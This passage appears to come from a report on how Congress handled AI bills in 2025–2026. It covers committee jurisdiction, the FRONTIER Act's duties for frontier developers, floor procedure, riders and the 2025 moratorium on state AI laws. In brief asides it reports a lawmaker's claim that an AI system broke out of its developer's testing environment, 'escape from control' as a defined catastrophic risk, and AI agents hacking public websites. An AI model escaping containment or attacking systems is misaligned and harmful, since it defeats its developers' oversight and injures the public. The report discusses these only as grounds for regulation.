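| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act: standards for detecting and labelling AI content | 35–0 | Cover music and visual content | Withdrawn: pilot on disclosure to users; age verification; sharing screen-time data for parental controls |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act: voluntary reporting and a database of flaws | 29–0 | None | None |
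| Workforce for AI Trust Act: fellowships and training | 35–0 | Research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy; support for independent testing | None |
| Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act: better measurement of data centres' energy and water use | 34–1 | Study of liquid cooling, with guidance for agencies | Withdrawn: one by Rivas |

The Science Committee took up the parts of each harm that the agencies it oversees can study. It treated deepfakes as a problem of detection and labelling, and data centres as a problem of measurement. Less than a month later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of 29 Bills* (2026) listed a Ratepayer Protection Act and a Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act, because that committee's jurisdiction includes household electricity costs.

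Jurisdiction isn't the only reason the House Science Committee favors light-touch bills. When it approved a similar set in September 2024, its chairman at the time, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, told FedScoop approvingly that the bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements". Axios (2024) shows that at least four of the ten bills, including the CREATE AI Act, were in that earlier set. None became law before that Congress ended, so an easy committee vote is weak evidence that a bill will get through the House.

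Nine of the eleven amendments in the "adopted" column came from Democrats, although Republicans held the majority. But in *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Republicans had voted down several of her party's priorities and barred others completely, threatening that a bill might otherwise be dropped. She mentioned young people's exposure to AI, data centres and community colleges.

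Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted NIST to study how data centres' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She said the majority "threatened to pull the bill if I even offered this amendment", though she wasn't sure whether staff or the chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, had made that decision. Babin replied that he encouraged debate but that nobody should assume the committee would consider or adopt an amendment merely because a member offered it.

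None of the three gave jurisdiction as the reason, and it would be an odd reason in the case of Rivas's amendment, since the Science Committee has jurisdiction over NIST and the bill was already about measuring energy and water use. Her account seems to fit the earlier model better, in which a chair would rather have no bill than an amended one. If her account is accurate, the threat worked because Rivas wanted the bill, and there was no recorded vote on her idea.

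Some majority members also withdrew amendments. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, withdrew one that would have raised the testing centre's authorised budget from $20 million to $100 million a year, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. Babin favoured an increase but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill with binding duties is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. In Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Houchin said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

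The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with the size of the developer.

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents, such as theft of the model or loss of control over it.
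- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and undergo an independent audit every year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed outside body to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

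Safeguards are adequate if they keep a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised criminal conduct or escape from control. If the outside body finds that such harm is imminent, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can restrict or suspend the model. A first order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The bill would also block some state laws on frontier safety, which has put off some safety advocates and Democrats.

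LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) reports that the House referred the bill on the day it was introduced to Energy and Commerce, and additionally to Science, "for a period to be subsequently determined by the Speaker". Each committee was to consider the provisions within its own jurisdiction. Energy and Commerce is therefore the primary committee, and if it acts, the Speaker can set a deadline for Science.

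The wording of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) suits the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill mentions interstate and foreign commerce in its title and repeatedly in its definitions, and a new Commerce Department official would run the scheme. Drafters would have good reason to use those words anyway, because Congress's constitutional power to regulate companies rests largely on its power over commerce between states. Trahan also sits on Energy and Commerce, and Obernolte chairs the Science subcommittee responsible for NIST.

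Narrowing the bill's subject probably helped too. The Great American AI Act, the draft it came from, covered cybersecurity, the workforce, education, research and international cooperation as well as catastrophic risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A bill that broad could have gone to half a dozen House committees. The draft's sections on the testing centre and shared computing for researchers also appeared as separate bills in the Science Committee's June markup, where nobody voted against either.

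If the FRONTIER Act became law, Energy and Commerce would have the first claim on later amendments to it. The act would also require Congress's auditors to report every year to that committee and to Senate Commerce, but not to Science, on the outside assessors. A routine referral in July could therefore shape who oversees frontier models for years.

The bill had not moved by early September. It was introduced three days after the Energy and Commerce Committee's July markup session, and at the end of November the July notice was still the newest on the committee's website. This doesn't prove that the chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, opposed the bill, since a complicated bill introduced just before an August recess and an election would have moved slowly even under a friendly chair. It will die with this Congress in January unless both chambers pass it first, and a new version would probably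 go to the same two committees.

### Four attempts at the Algorithmic Accountability Act

The Algorithmic Accountability Act has not become law since Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, first introduced it in April 2019, so lack of time can't be the explanation. The bill would require bias assessments for several kinds of decision, including hiring and lending. Separate bills on each kind might have gone to the committees on labour, banking and housing, but because this one relies on the FTC for enforcement, the House sent it to Energy and Commerce and the Senate sent it to Commerce.

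The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and it went to the same committees each time. Neither committee had marked it up by the end of 2025. A hostile chair can't be the whole reason, because Democrats chaired Energy and Commerce from 2019 to 2022 and Senate Commerce in 2021 and 2022.

A similar proposal got out of committee once, as part of a larger bill. In July 2022 Energy and Commerce voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required large companies to assess their algorithms. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected that it would weaken her state's privacy protections, and it never got a floor vote. In 2024, when Republicans ran the committee, they removed the civil rights and algorithm provisions from a new privacy bill before a planned markup, then cancelled the markup. The discrimination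 rules may have needed a privacy bill to advance, and privacy bills faced opposition for other reasons. Members never voted on the rules separately, so it is hard to tell how much support they had on their own.

### Which Senate committees hold which harms

The Senate divides jurisdiction over AI harms among at least six committees. The table follows a May 2026 guide for congressional staff by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, and adds the bills above.

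| Senate committee | AI harms within its reach | Source of its claim |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Catastrophic risk from frontier models; removal of deepfakes by websites; discrimination treated as consumer protection | Interstate commerce, the FTC and NIST |
| Judiciary | Crimes and lawsuits over intimate images and child abuse material; legal liability for AI harm | Criminal law, the courts and the Justice Department |
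| Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | The government's own use of AI; help with biological, nuclear and cyber weapons | The Department of Homeland Security and the running of government |
| Armed Services | AI in weapons, targeting and nuclear command | The Defense Department |
| Banking | Exports of advanced chips; discrimination in lending | Export controls and banks |
| Energy and Natural Resources | Data centres' demand for power; testing of models at national laboratories | The Energy Department |

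Chip exports are especially awkward because the Banking Committee handles them in the Senate and the Foreign Affairs Committee handles them in the House, and these two committees, which have little else in common, have to agree. Jurisdiction over discrimination depends on the type of decision involved, and employment cases can go to a seventh committee, on labour.

Catastrophic risk draws the most competing claims because no part of government is clearly responsible for it yet. The FRONTIER Act would put oversight in the Commerce Department. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trahan defended choosing Commerce as a way to keep safety work "out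 in the open" and away from the national security agencies. The choice of department also affects which committee chairs can claim the bill. Hickenlooper's proposed select committee is appealing partly because it would merge these claims.

In the Senate, the Commerce Committee under Cruz has had the strongest claim to AI legislation. He told reporters in September 2026 that the committee was working on a possible AI markup, but that it depended on bipartisan agreement. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks at that point. She opposes a light-touch approach and any preemption that comes with a weak federal standard, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she has her own framework for catastrophic risk. She is in line to become chair in January, which would change the committee's priorities but not its jurisdiction.

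### Can a committee really stop a bill?

Political scientists long treated committees as if they had a veto, since so many bills die in them. But Christophe Crombez, Tim Groseclose and Keith Krehbiel argued in *Gatekeeping* (2006) that legislatures rarely give committees a formal right to stop a bill for good, and that a majority would have little reason to create one.

The earlier example helps explain why. In it, the chair, at 20, holds back a bill that colleagues would amend to 50, though both the chair and the median member would prefer a law at 20 to the existing one at 10. A majority that controls its own rules could make both better off by promising the chair a vote without amendments. On this view, a bill that stays in committee for years may be one that the majority doesn't much want.

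Congress can bypass a committee. House members can use a discharge petition once a committee has had a bill for thirty legislative days, and House leaders can bring up a bill that no committee has reported. Senate leaders can place a bill directly on the full chamber's calendar. In February 1964 the Senate voted 54 to 37 to do this with the House-passed civil rights bill, which kept it out of Eastland's committee.

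The usual reply is that these routes are hard to use. Signing a petition makes enemies, and most members lack the time to master a subject that the committee's members have studied for years. Shepsle and Weingast added that committee members usually negotiate the final text with the other chamber, so colleagues who bypass them may have to deal with them later. This argument has weakened because Congress now holds few formal conferences between the chambers, and party leaders settle many final texts.

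Mark Warner tried the easiest route on 29 September 2026, when he asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill so new that it had no number, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with 45 days' access to new frontier models before release. Cruz's objection was enough to stop it.

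Any other senator could have objected as Cruz did, so his objection is weak evidence that committee chairs have special power. He said that the bill gave the board too much authority and that federal standards must also address the patchwork of state laws. He also warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". At the time, he was working on a rival bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. To press the bill further, Warner would have needed floor time, which Thune controlled.

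A committee chair who opposes a bill can do little to stop party leaders from advancing it, but can more easily block ordinary members, who must organise in public while the chair only has to wait. A chair's support does not guarantee a floor vote either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. On 16 September, ten members from both parties, including Obernolte, urged House leaders to take up the AI bills that committees had already reported, of which they counted dozens (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Speaker Johnson had said the day before that AI companies could "self-regulate".

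## Who controls the floor of the US Congress

A bill approved by a committee is eligible for a floor vote but isn't guaranteed one. House clerks add the bill to a list called a calendar, and most bills on the list are still there when the Congress ends. To get off the calendar, a bill needs floor time, which the leaders give out, and enough votes for the procedure they choose.

| Route to a vote | Who can start it | Votes needed | Debate and amendments |
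|---|---|---|---|
| House: suspension of the rules | A member whom the Speaker agrees to call on | Two thirds of those voting | 40 minutes; no amendments from the floor |
| House: special rule | The Rules Committee | A majority for the rule, then a majority for the bill | Whatever the rule allows |
| House: discharge petition | Any member, once a committee has had the bill for 30 legislative days | 218 signatures, then a majority | Depends on the petition |
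| Senate: unanimous consent | Any senator | No senator objects | Usually none |
| Senate: motion to proceed | By custom, the majority leader | 60 to end debate, then a majority | Often a week or more; amendments if the leader leaves room |

### Getting a vote in the House

For each major bill, the Rules Committee writes a special rule that sets the length of debate and lists the amendments members may offer. The majority party holds nine of the committee's thirteen seats, and the Speaker in effect picks those nine members. A closed rule allows no amendments, so the House must accept or reject the bill as written, the same kind of choice Oregon voters faced in Romer and Rosenthal's study.

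The House must adopt the rule before it can debate the bill. Members of the majority party traditionally vote for their leaders' rules even when they dislike the bill, and no rule failed from 2002 until 2023. In June 2023 a group of hard-line Republicans, angry about a debt deal, voted down a rule, and small groups have done so several times since. A Speaker with a narrow majority can no longer count on winning these votes.

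The House can pass a bill under suspension of the rules without a special rule, but this takes a two-thirds majority, which usually requires many votes from the minority party. The House passes most of its bills this way, and most of them are uncontroversial. The Speaker still decides which bills are considered under suspension, so wide support doesn't guarantee a vote.

A discharge petition is the one route to a House floor vote that the Speaker doesn't control. In November 2025, after House leaders had resisted for months, a petition forced a vote on releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The measure passed 427 to 1. Before the petition succeeded, the voting record didn't show how much support the measure had.

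### Getting a vote in the Senate

The Senate majority leader's main power comes from custom. When several senators want to speak, the presiding officer calls on the leader first, so the leader can move to take up a bill before anyone else can. But senators can filibuster that motion by debating it for as long as they like. Ending the debate, called cloture, takes 60 votes, and opponents can force one cloture vote on the motion and another on the bill. Each vote comes after a day's wait and can be followed by up to 30 more hours of debate. Even a bill with 60 supporters can take up more than a week, so it has to be a high priority for the leader to bring it up.

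The Senate passes most bills by unanimous consent, which can take less than a minute. Staff first check with every office, and a senator who plans to object can place a hold on the bill. Senators also use holds to bargain. In the Senate's record of 29 April, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), one senator offered to stop blocking Rand Paul's bill about a Boys & Girls Club in Paducah, Kentucky, if Paul lifted his hold on a "Spy Fridge" bill. The senator making the offer said every other senator supported the "Spy Fridge" bill.

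A single objection blocks only quick passage by unanimous consent, but most bills have no other route through the Senate. Mark Warner's proposal for an AI Safety Board failed this way in September 2026, when Ted Cruz objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that two other Warner bills, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency, had passed the Senate and were going to the House. Warner had the same colleagues and the same modest influence over the schedule for all three bills, but only the AI bill had a powerful opponent.

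### The president

Once both chambers pass the same text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does nothing while Congress is in session, it becomes law.

The earlier model put the override pivot at a fixed place on the scale, but members' positions can move when the president objects. In late 2025 Donald Trump vetoed a bill to help finish a water pipeline in Colorado. Both chambers had passed the bill without a recorded vote, but the House's 248 to 177 vote to override him in January 2026 fell 36 votes short. Many Republicans who had let the bill through weren't willing to defy the president. A large vote for an AI bill would therefore be weak evidence that Congress could override a veto.

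### Does the majority party run the floor?

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued in *Legislative Leviathan* (1993) and *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that the House majority party acts as a cartel. Its members run for re-election under one label, and a public split damages that label for everyone. They therefore give their leaders control of the calendar and the committees, including the Rules Committee, and expect those leaders to keep off the floor any bill that would split the party. Dennis Hastert, a Republican Speaker, said in 2004 that he would schedule only bills that a "majority of the majority" supported.

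The theory is mainly about gatekeeping. In this theory, leaders can nearly always block a bill that most of their party opposes, but can pass a bill of their own only when the party is fairly united.

To test whether the majority party controls the agenda, Cox and McCubbins counted rolls. A party is rolled when a bill passes despite opposition from most of its voting members. Its roll rate is the share of final-passage votes on which it is rolled. From the late 1870s to the late 1990s, the majority party's rate averaged about 2% and the minority's roughly 25%. The majority's rate stayed low even in the mid-twentieth century, when southern Democrats often voted with Republicans and might have been expected to pass bills that most Democrats disliked.

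Keith Krehbiel objected in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (2007) that a gap between the parties could appear even if leaders had no power. To see why, suppose that on the strictness scale from the earlier model, the middle member of the House is at 45, the middle member of the majority party at 30 and the middle member of the minority party at 70. If nobody controls the agenda and members can amend freely, every law that comes up moves to 45.

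Most of the majority party will vote against the change if the old law was between 15 and 45, because the old law is then closer to 30 than 45 is. Most of the minority will vote against it if the old law was between 45 and 95. If existing laws are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the majority party is rolled on 30% of bills and the minority on 50%.

A roll rate of 30% is far above 2%, but laws aren't spread evenly. If the other party wrote most of them when it was in power, they will mostly lie above 45, and the majority's roll rate will fall towards zero even if its leaders do nothing. Krehbiel's objection shows only that a low roll rate is poor evidence of leaders' strength unless one knows where the old laws were, not that leaders are weak.

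A change of rules is a better test, since members' preferences shouldn't change overnight with the rules. In 1988 Colorado voters approved a measure, known as GAVEL, that required committees to vote on every bill. Cox, Thad Kousser and McCubbins reported in *Party Power or Preferences?* (2010) that the majority party suffered more rolls afterwards. That supports the cartel theory, although the result may not apply to the US House, which has a much larger workload.

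Speakers also allow rolls when they think the bill matters enough. In April 2024 Mike Johnson brought military aid for Ukraine to the floor. It passed 311 to 112, with most Republicans voting against it and no Democrats joining them. One of those Republicans, Marjorie Taylor Greene, tried to remove him as Speaker a few weeks later, and Democrats helped him keep the job. So a Speaker can pass an AI bill that most of his party dislikes, but only if he thinks it is worth risking his job.

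### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Hardly anyone in either party voted against the deepfake ban, so it never tested the party's tolerance in this way. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar first introduced it in June 2024.

| Date | Stage | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | The Senate passes the first version | Unanimous consent |
| January 2025 | The Congress ends without a House vote, so the bill dies | None |
| 16 January 2025 | Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduce it | None needed |
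| 13 February 2025 | The Senate passes it | Unanimous consent |
| 8 April 2025 | The House Energy and Commerce Committee approves a House version | 49–1 |
| 28 April 2025 | The House passes the Senate's text under suspension of the rules | 409–2 |
| 19 May 2025 | Trump signs it | None needed |

The second attempt took four months. The bill received 409 of the 411 votes cast in the House, 135 more than it needed to pass under suspension of the rules. The House passed the Senate's text instead of its own version, so the bill went straight to the president. Any change would have sent it back to the Senate, where a single objection could have stopped it.

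Fast procedures suit a bill like the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, which almost nobody defends, and requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. It avoided contentious subjects such as preemption of state AI laws, and several large technology companies supported it. Melania Trump campaigned for it, which removed any doubt about a veto and gave House leaders a reason to schedule the vote they had not held in 2024.

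Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people would use the removal rule to take down lawful speech, because websites facing a deadline tend to delete content before checking it. Suspension speeds up passage but doesn't allow floor amendments, so House members who shared that worry couldn't propose a narrower rule and could only vote for or against the whole bill. Two members voted against it.

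Axios (2024) reported that the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, failed on the Senate floor in June 2024 because Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who thought the bill too broad, objected. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, complained that "only one member" had blocked it. He controlled the Senate's schedule and could have tried for 60 votes, but that would have taken days that he preferred to spend on something else. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent six weeks later, but it died in the House without a vote.

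### September 2026

None of the eleven AI bills that House committees cleared over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September, and lack of time doesn't explain this well. Under suspension of the rules, all eleven would have needed at most seven hours and twenty minutes of debate. Ten of them may have been the Science Committee's near-unanimous bills, which Rep. Lofgren's office said in June she hoped the House would take up before the Congress ended. The House left Washington on about 18 September and wasn't due back until after the elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, NPR).

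Leaders may have routine reasons, rather than hostility, for not bringing the AI bills to the floor. Republican guidelines discourage leaders from using suspension for bills that create new programmes or lack a cost estimate, and some of the AI bills create programmes. Leaders also often save uncontroversial bills for the end of a Congress.

The leaders did find time that week for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to keep the cost of data centres off household electricity bills. St. George described the coming vote as bipartisan. Members of both parties hear from constituents about electricity bills, and the issue lets them respond to public worry about AI without taking a position on how companies build it.

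Johnson didn't grant the Democrats' request to delay the recess, and they had no quick way to force a vote. A discharge petition wasn't available for the FRONTIER Act because its sponsors had introduced it in late July, and the House had met for far fewer than 30 days since then.

Johnson openly described the industry's warnings about human extinction as overstated and told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 29 September, after a White House lunch with technology executives, he promised "steady hands at the wheel" and praised a statement of principles the companies had offered, but he committed to no legislation, Roll Call reported.

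Trump went further, calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Asked on the 29th why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." That day, he and the executives signed a joint commitment that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The document also states that writing its steps into law or regulation might eventually be sensible, which sponsors of a bill could cite to him.

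John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took a different position. "Guardrails there make sense to me," he said of frontier models, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). He was also writing a bill with Cruz and Klobuchar. Sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027 and expected it to be introduced within days. The draft would have given companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

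The bill didn't appear, and by 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that, without bipartisan agreement, any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The two chambers seem to have stalled for different reasons. In the House, the man who controlled the floor didn't want a safety law, so cartel theory, or at least gatekeeping, gives a reasonable account. In the Senate, gatekeeping explains little, because the majority leader and the chair of the main committee both wanted a law but couldn't agree on a text with enough Democrats. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reported that lawmakers were divided on AI even within their own parties. Roll Call noted that Republican senators hadn't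 discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly lunch on 15 September. The majority whip, John Barrasso, saw no agreement close enough to bring to a vote.

Warner told the Senate that every member he had spoken to, from both parties, thought Congress needed to act. He may well have been right, but senators can agree that something must pass without 60 of them supporting any particular bill.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

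Thune's position also decided what happened to the main rival Senate bill. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department to measure, among other things, the risk that people lose control of an advanced system. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a system or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Senate sent the bill to Cruz's Commerce Committee.

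A year later the bill had not advanced, and its sponsors wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. They cited recent incidents in which groups of AI agents had hacked into public websites, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley told reporters that the government was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". On 30 September he called for new rules at a Senate hearing and promised another bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his stance as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

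Hawley and Blumenthal had a bipartisan bill, news coverage and a majority leader, Thune, who favoured guardrails in principle. But Thune was working on his own bill, and a vote on theirs would have put pressure on his talks. The sponsors could have moved to take up their bill, but senators rarely try this against the majority leader, and they would have needed 60 votes. Their bill appears to have had neither a committee vote nor a floor vote by early December.

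John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek quick passage by unanimous consent on 16 September of a bill requiring a shutdown mechanism controlled by companies, not the government. He wasn't sure whether anyone would object. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that anything broader "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably in the lame-duck session too.

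### After the midterms

Republicans lost both chambers on 3 November but kept control of the floor for the next two months. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had wanted Congress to use this period for AI, but the House struggled to get much done. In the week before Thanksgiving, nine Republicans and three Democrats missed every vote, which left Republicans without a working majority. Leaders cancelled a procedural vote on two Republican bills after 14 Republicans failed to appear, according to *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (Rosenberg, 2026). The House voted 401 to 0 to pass a bill on how Congress estimates savings from preventive health care, then adjourned until 30 November.

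In principle, those conditions favour small AI bills. A majority that can't get enough of its own members to the floor can still pass bills the minority also supports, such as the Science Committee's ten. Absences are a weak reason not to schedule these bills, because passage under suspension of the rules depends only on the members who vote.

The House returned on 30 November and passed a batch of bills, at least one of them under suspension. Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026), a tracker of official records, shows that the batch included measures on epilepsy and on lung cancer in women. The next day the House accepted the Senate's version of a larger package, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, by 249 to 176. That was short of the two-thirds needed under suspension, so leaders could evidently still win an ordinary majority vote when they cared about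 the outcome. Trump signed the act on 3 December.

Neither chamber appears to have voted on a frontier safety bill by then. Any such bill has to pass both chambers before the Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it reaches the president after about 22 December, his ten days to sign or veto it will run out after Congress has gone, so he can block it by leaving it unsigned, and Congress will have no chance to override him.

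## Must-pass bills and riders in Congress

An AI measure that can't get its own floor time can still become law as part of a bill that leaders feel bound to pass. In *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012), E. Scott Adler and John Wilkerson trace such bills to deadlines that make much of Congress's agenda compulsory. Agencies need new spending laws every year, and many programmes have expiry dates, which lawmakers include partly so that a later Congress will review the programme. These deadlines arrive whoever is in charge, so they use up floor time before leaders can choose among discretionary bills, which include nearly every AI bill.

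"Must-pass" describes how leaders usually behave and has no legal meaning. The pressure is strongest for spending laws, because agencies without money have to close. The yearly defence authorisation is less urgent because a separate law funds the Pentagon. Without the authorisation, the department could still operate but would lose the authority for some bonuses and new construction. Congress passes one anyway, and the bill for fiscal 2026 was on course to be the 65th in a row, according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025). Congress has missed other deadlines. The government's authority for warrantless surveillance expired in June 2026, and six months later Congress had still not renewed it.

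### What a rider gains from its vehicle

In the earlier example of a contested harm, the law stood at 10 on the strictness scale and the president was at 15, so he would accept nothing above 20. Suppose the same rule is now part of a defence bill that the president and every other vetoer value as much as a 30-point move on the scale. The president would previously accept a rule up to 5 points from his ideal, and will now accept one up to 35 points away. Ignoring veto overrides, the setter at 100 can get a law at 50 instead of 20.

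Riders can also loosen the law. The setter at 5, who could previously only keep bills off the floor, can now get a law at 5 passed by attaching it to the defence bill, because the median member would rather accept a laxer AI rule than lose the defence bill.

These gains depend on keeping a clean version of the defence bill, one without the rider, off the floor. If members can vote for that version, the extra 30 points disappear, so a rider's opponents often ask for a clean bill instead of attacking the rider.

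### Who decides what rides on the defence bill

The House Rules Committee can let members offer amendments to the defence bill on unrelated subjects by waiving the germaneness requirement. Debate lasts up to 10 minutes on an amendment considered alone and up to 40 minutes on a group, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*.

The Senate has no general germaneness rule, so senators can try to attach almost anything to a bill. Any senator can also gain leverage by objecting to a quick schedule. In 2025 senators who wanted votes on their own amendments held up the defence bill for about a month. The agreement that ended the delay gave 17 amendments separate votes and put 48 less controversial ones into a manager's package, which the Senate adopted by voice vote (Roll Call, *Senate passes NDAA after securing amendments deal*, 2025).

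The two armed services committees then merge the House and Senate versions. In practice, their chairs and senior minority members settle most of the text with party leaders. By custom, they consult the leaders of any other committee whose jurisdiction a provision touches, which gives those leaders something close to a veto over that provision. Each chamber then votes yes or no on the compromise text, which ran to almost 3,100 pages for fiscal 2026.

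Leaders also choose which bill will carry the final text. According to the House Rules Committee's *S. 1071* (2025), the House put the fiscal 2026 text into a bill that the Senate had already passed, which originally dealt with removing one man's remains from a military cemetery in Texas. Because the bill was returning from the House, senators could not filibuster the majority leader's motion to take it up. Ending debate on the bill still required 60 votes, and the Senate Press Gallery (2025) recorded 76.

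### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

The reconciliation procedure lets the Senate change taxes and spending by a simple majority. Under the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, the House and Senate first agree on a budget resolution that instructs particular committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The committees write the changes, and the budget committees combine them into one bill. The Senate can debate that bill for only 20 hours, so opponents can't filibuster it, though the president can still veto it.

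The Byrd rule, which the West Virginia senator Robert Byrd proposed in 1985, stops senators from using this route for everything else. It excludes a provision if, among other tests, the provision

- changes neither spending nor revenue,
- falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that wrote it,
- adds to the deficit after the years that the bill covers, or
- has a budget effect that is "merely incidental" to its policy purpose.

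Any senator can object to a provision on these grounds. The presiding officer then normally follows the Senate Parliamentarian's advice, and keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes. The rule doesn't apply in the House, so it can pass a provision that has little chance of surviving in the Senate.

A requirement that companies test hiring software for bias would almost certainly fail the Byrd rule, because it barely affects the federal budget. More money for NIST's AI testing centre would probably satisfy the rule. Conditions on federal grants are harder to classify.

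Reconciliation also requires a fairly united majority. The Trump administration wanted to pass $350 billion of its 2027 defence request this way, but in November 2026 Thune called it an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes for a large defence package (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*, 2026).

### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

The most important AI rider so far would have stopped states from regulating AI. Its supporters tried both vehicles within a year.

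In May 2025 Republicans were using reconciliation to pass a large tax and spending bill, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee was writing part of it. Axios reported that the committee approved its communications section 29 to 24. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models". The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems, partly with AI, which gave the clause a thin connection to the budget. Jay Obernolte argued that small companies couldn't afford to comply with different rules in each state. At this stage, the committee's Republican majority could put the moratorium into a bill that the president badly wanted without winning over any Democrats.

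On 22 May the House passed the bill by 215 to 214. House leaders now controlled the text, and members had no separate vote on the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene said in June that she hadn't known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill and would have voted no if she had. Her vote alone could have defeated the bill, although leaders would probably have dropped the moratorium to keep her support.

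In the Senate, control passed to Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough. A flat ban on state AI laws was very likely to fail the Byrd rule, so Cruz rewrote it to require states that took federal broadband money to stop enforcing their AI laws. MacDonough at first accepted this version, then asked him to make clear that it applied only to $500 million of new funds. Maria Cantwell argued that the wording still put the existing $42 billion broadband programme at risk.

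The rewrite changed what the measure could do. If only the new money was at stake, an average state could have kept its AI laws by giving up roughly $10 million. A large state that valued its laws would have found that an easy choice.

Cruz then needed votes. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about children's safety and her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for state laws on both subjects. She abandoned the deal a day later, after critics pointed out that the exemptions didn't cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

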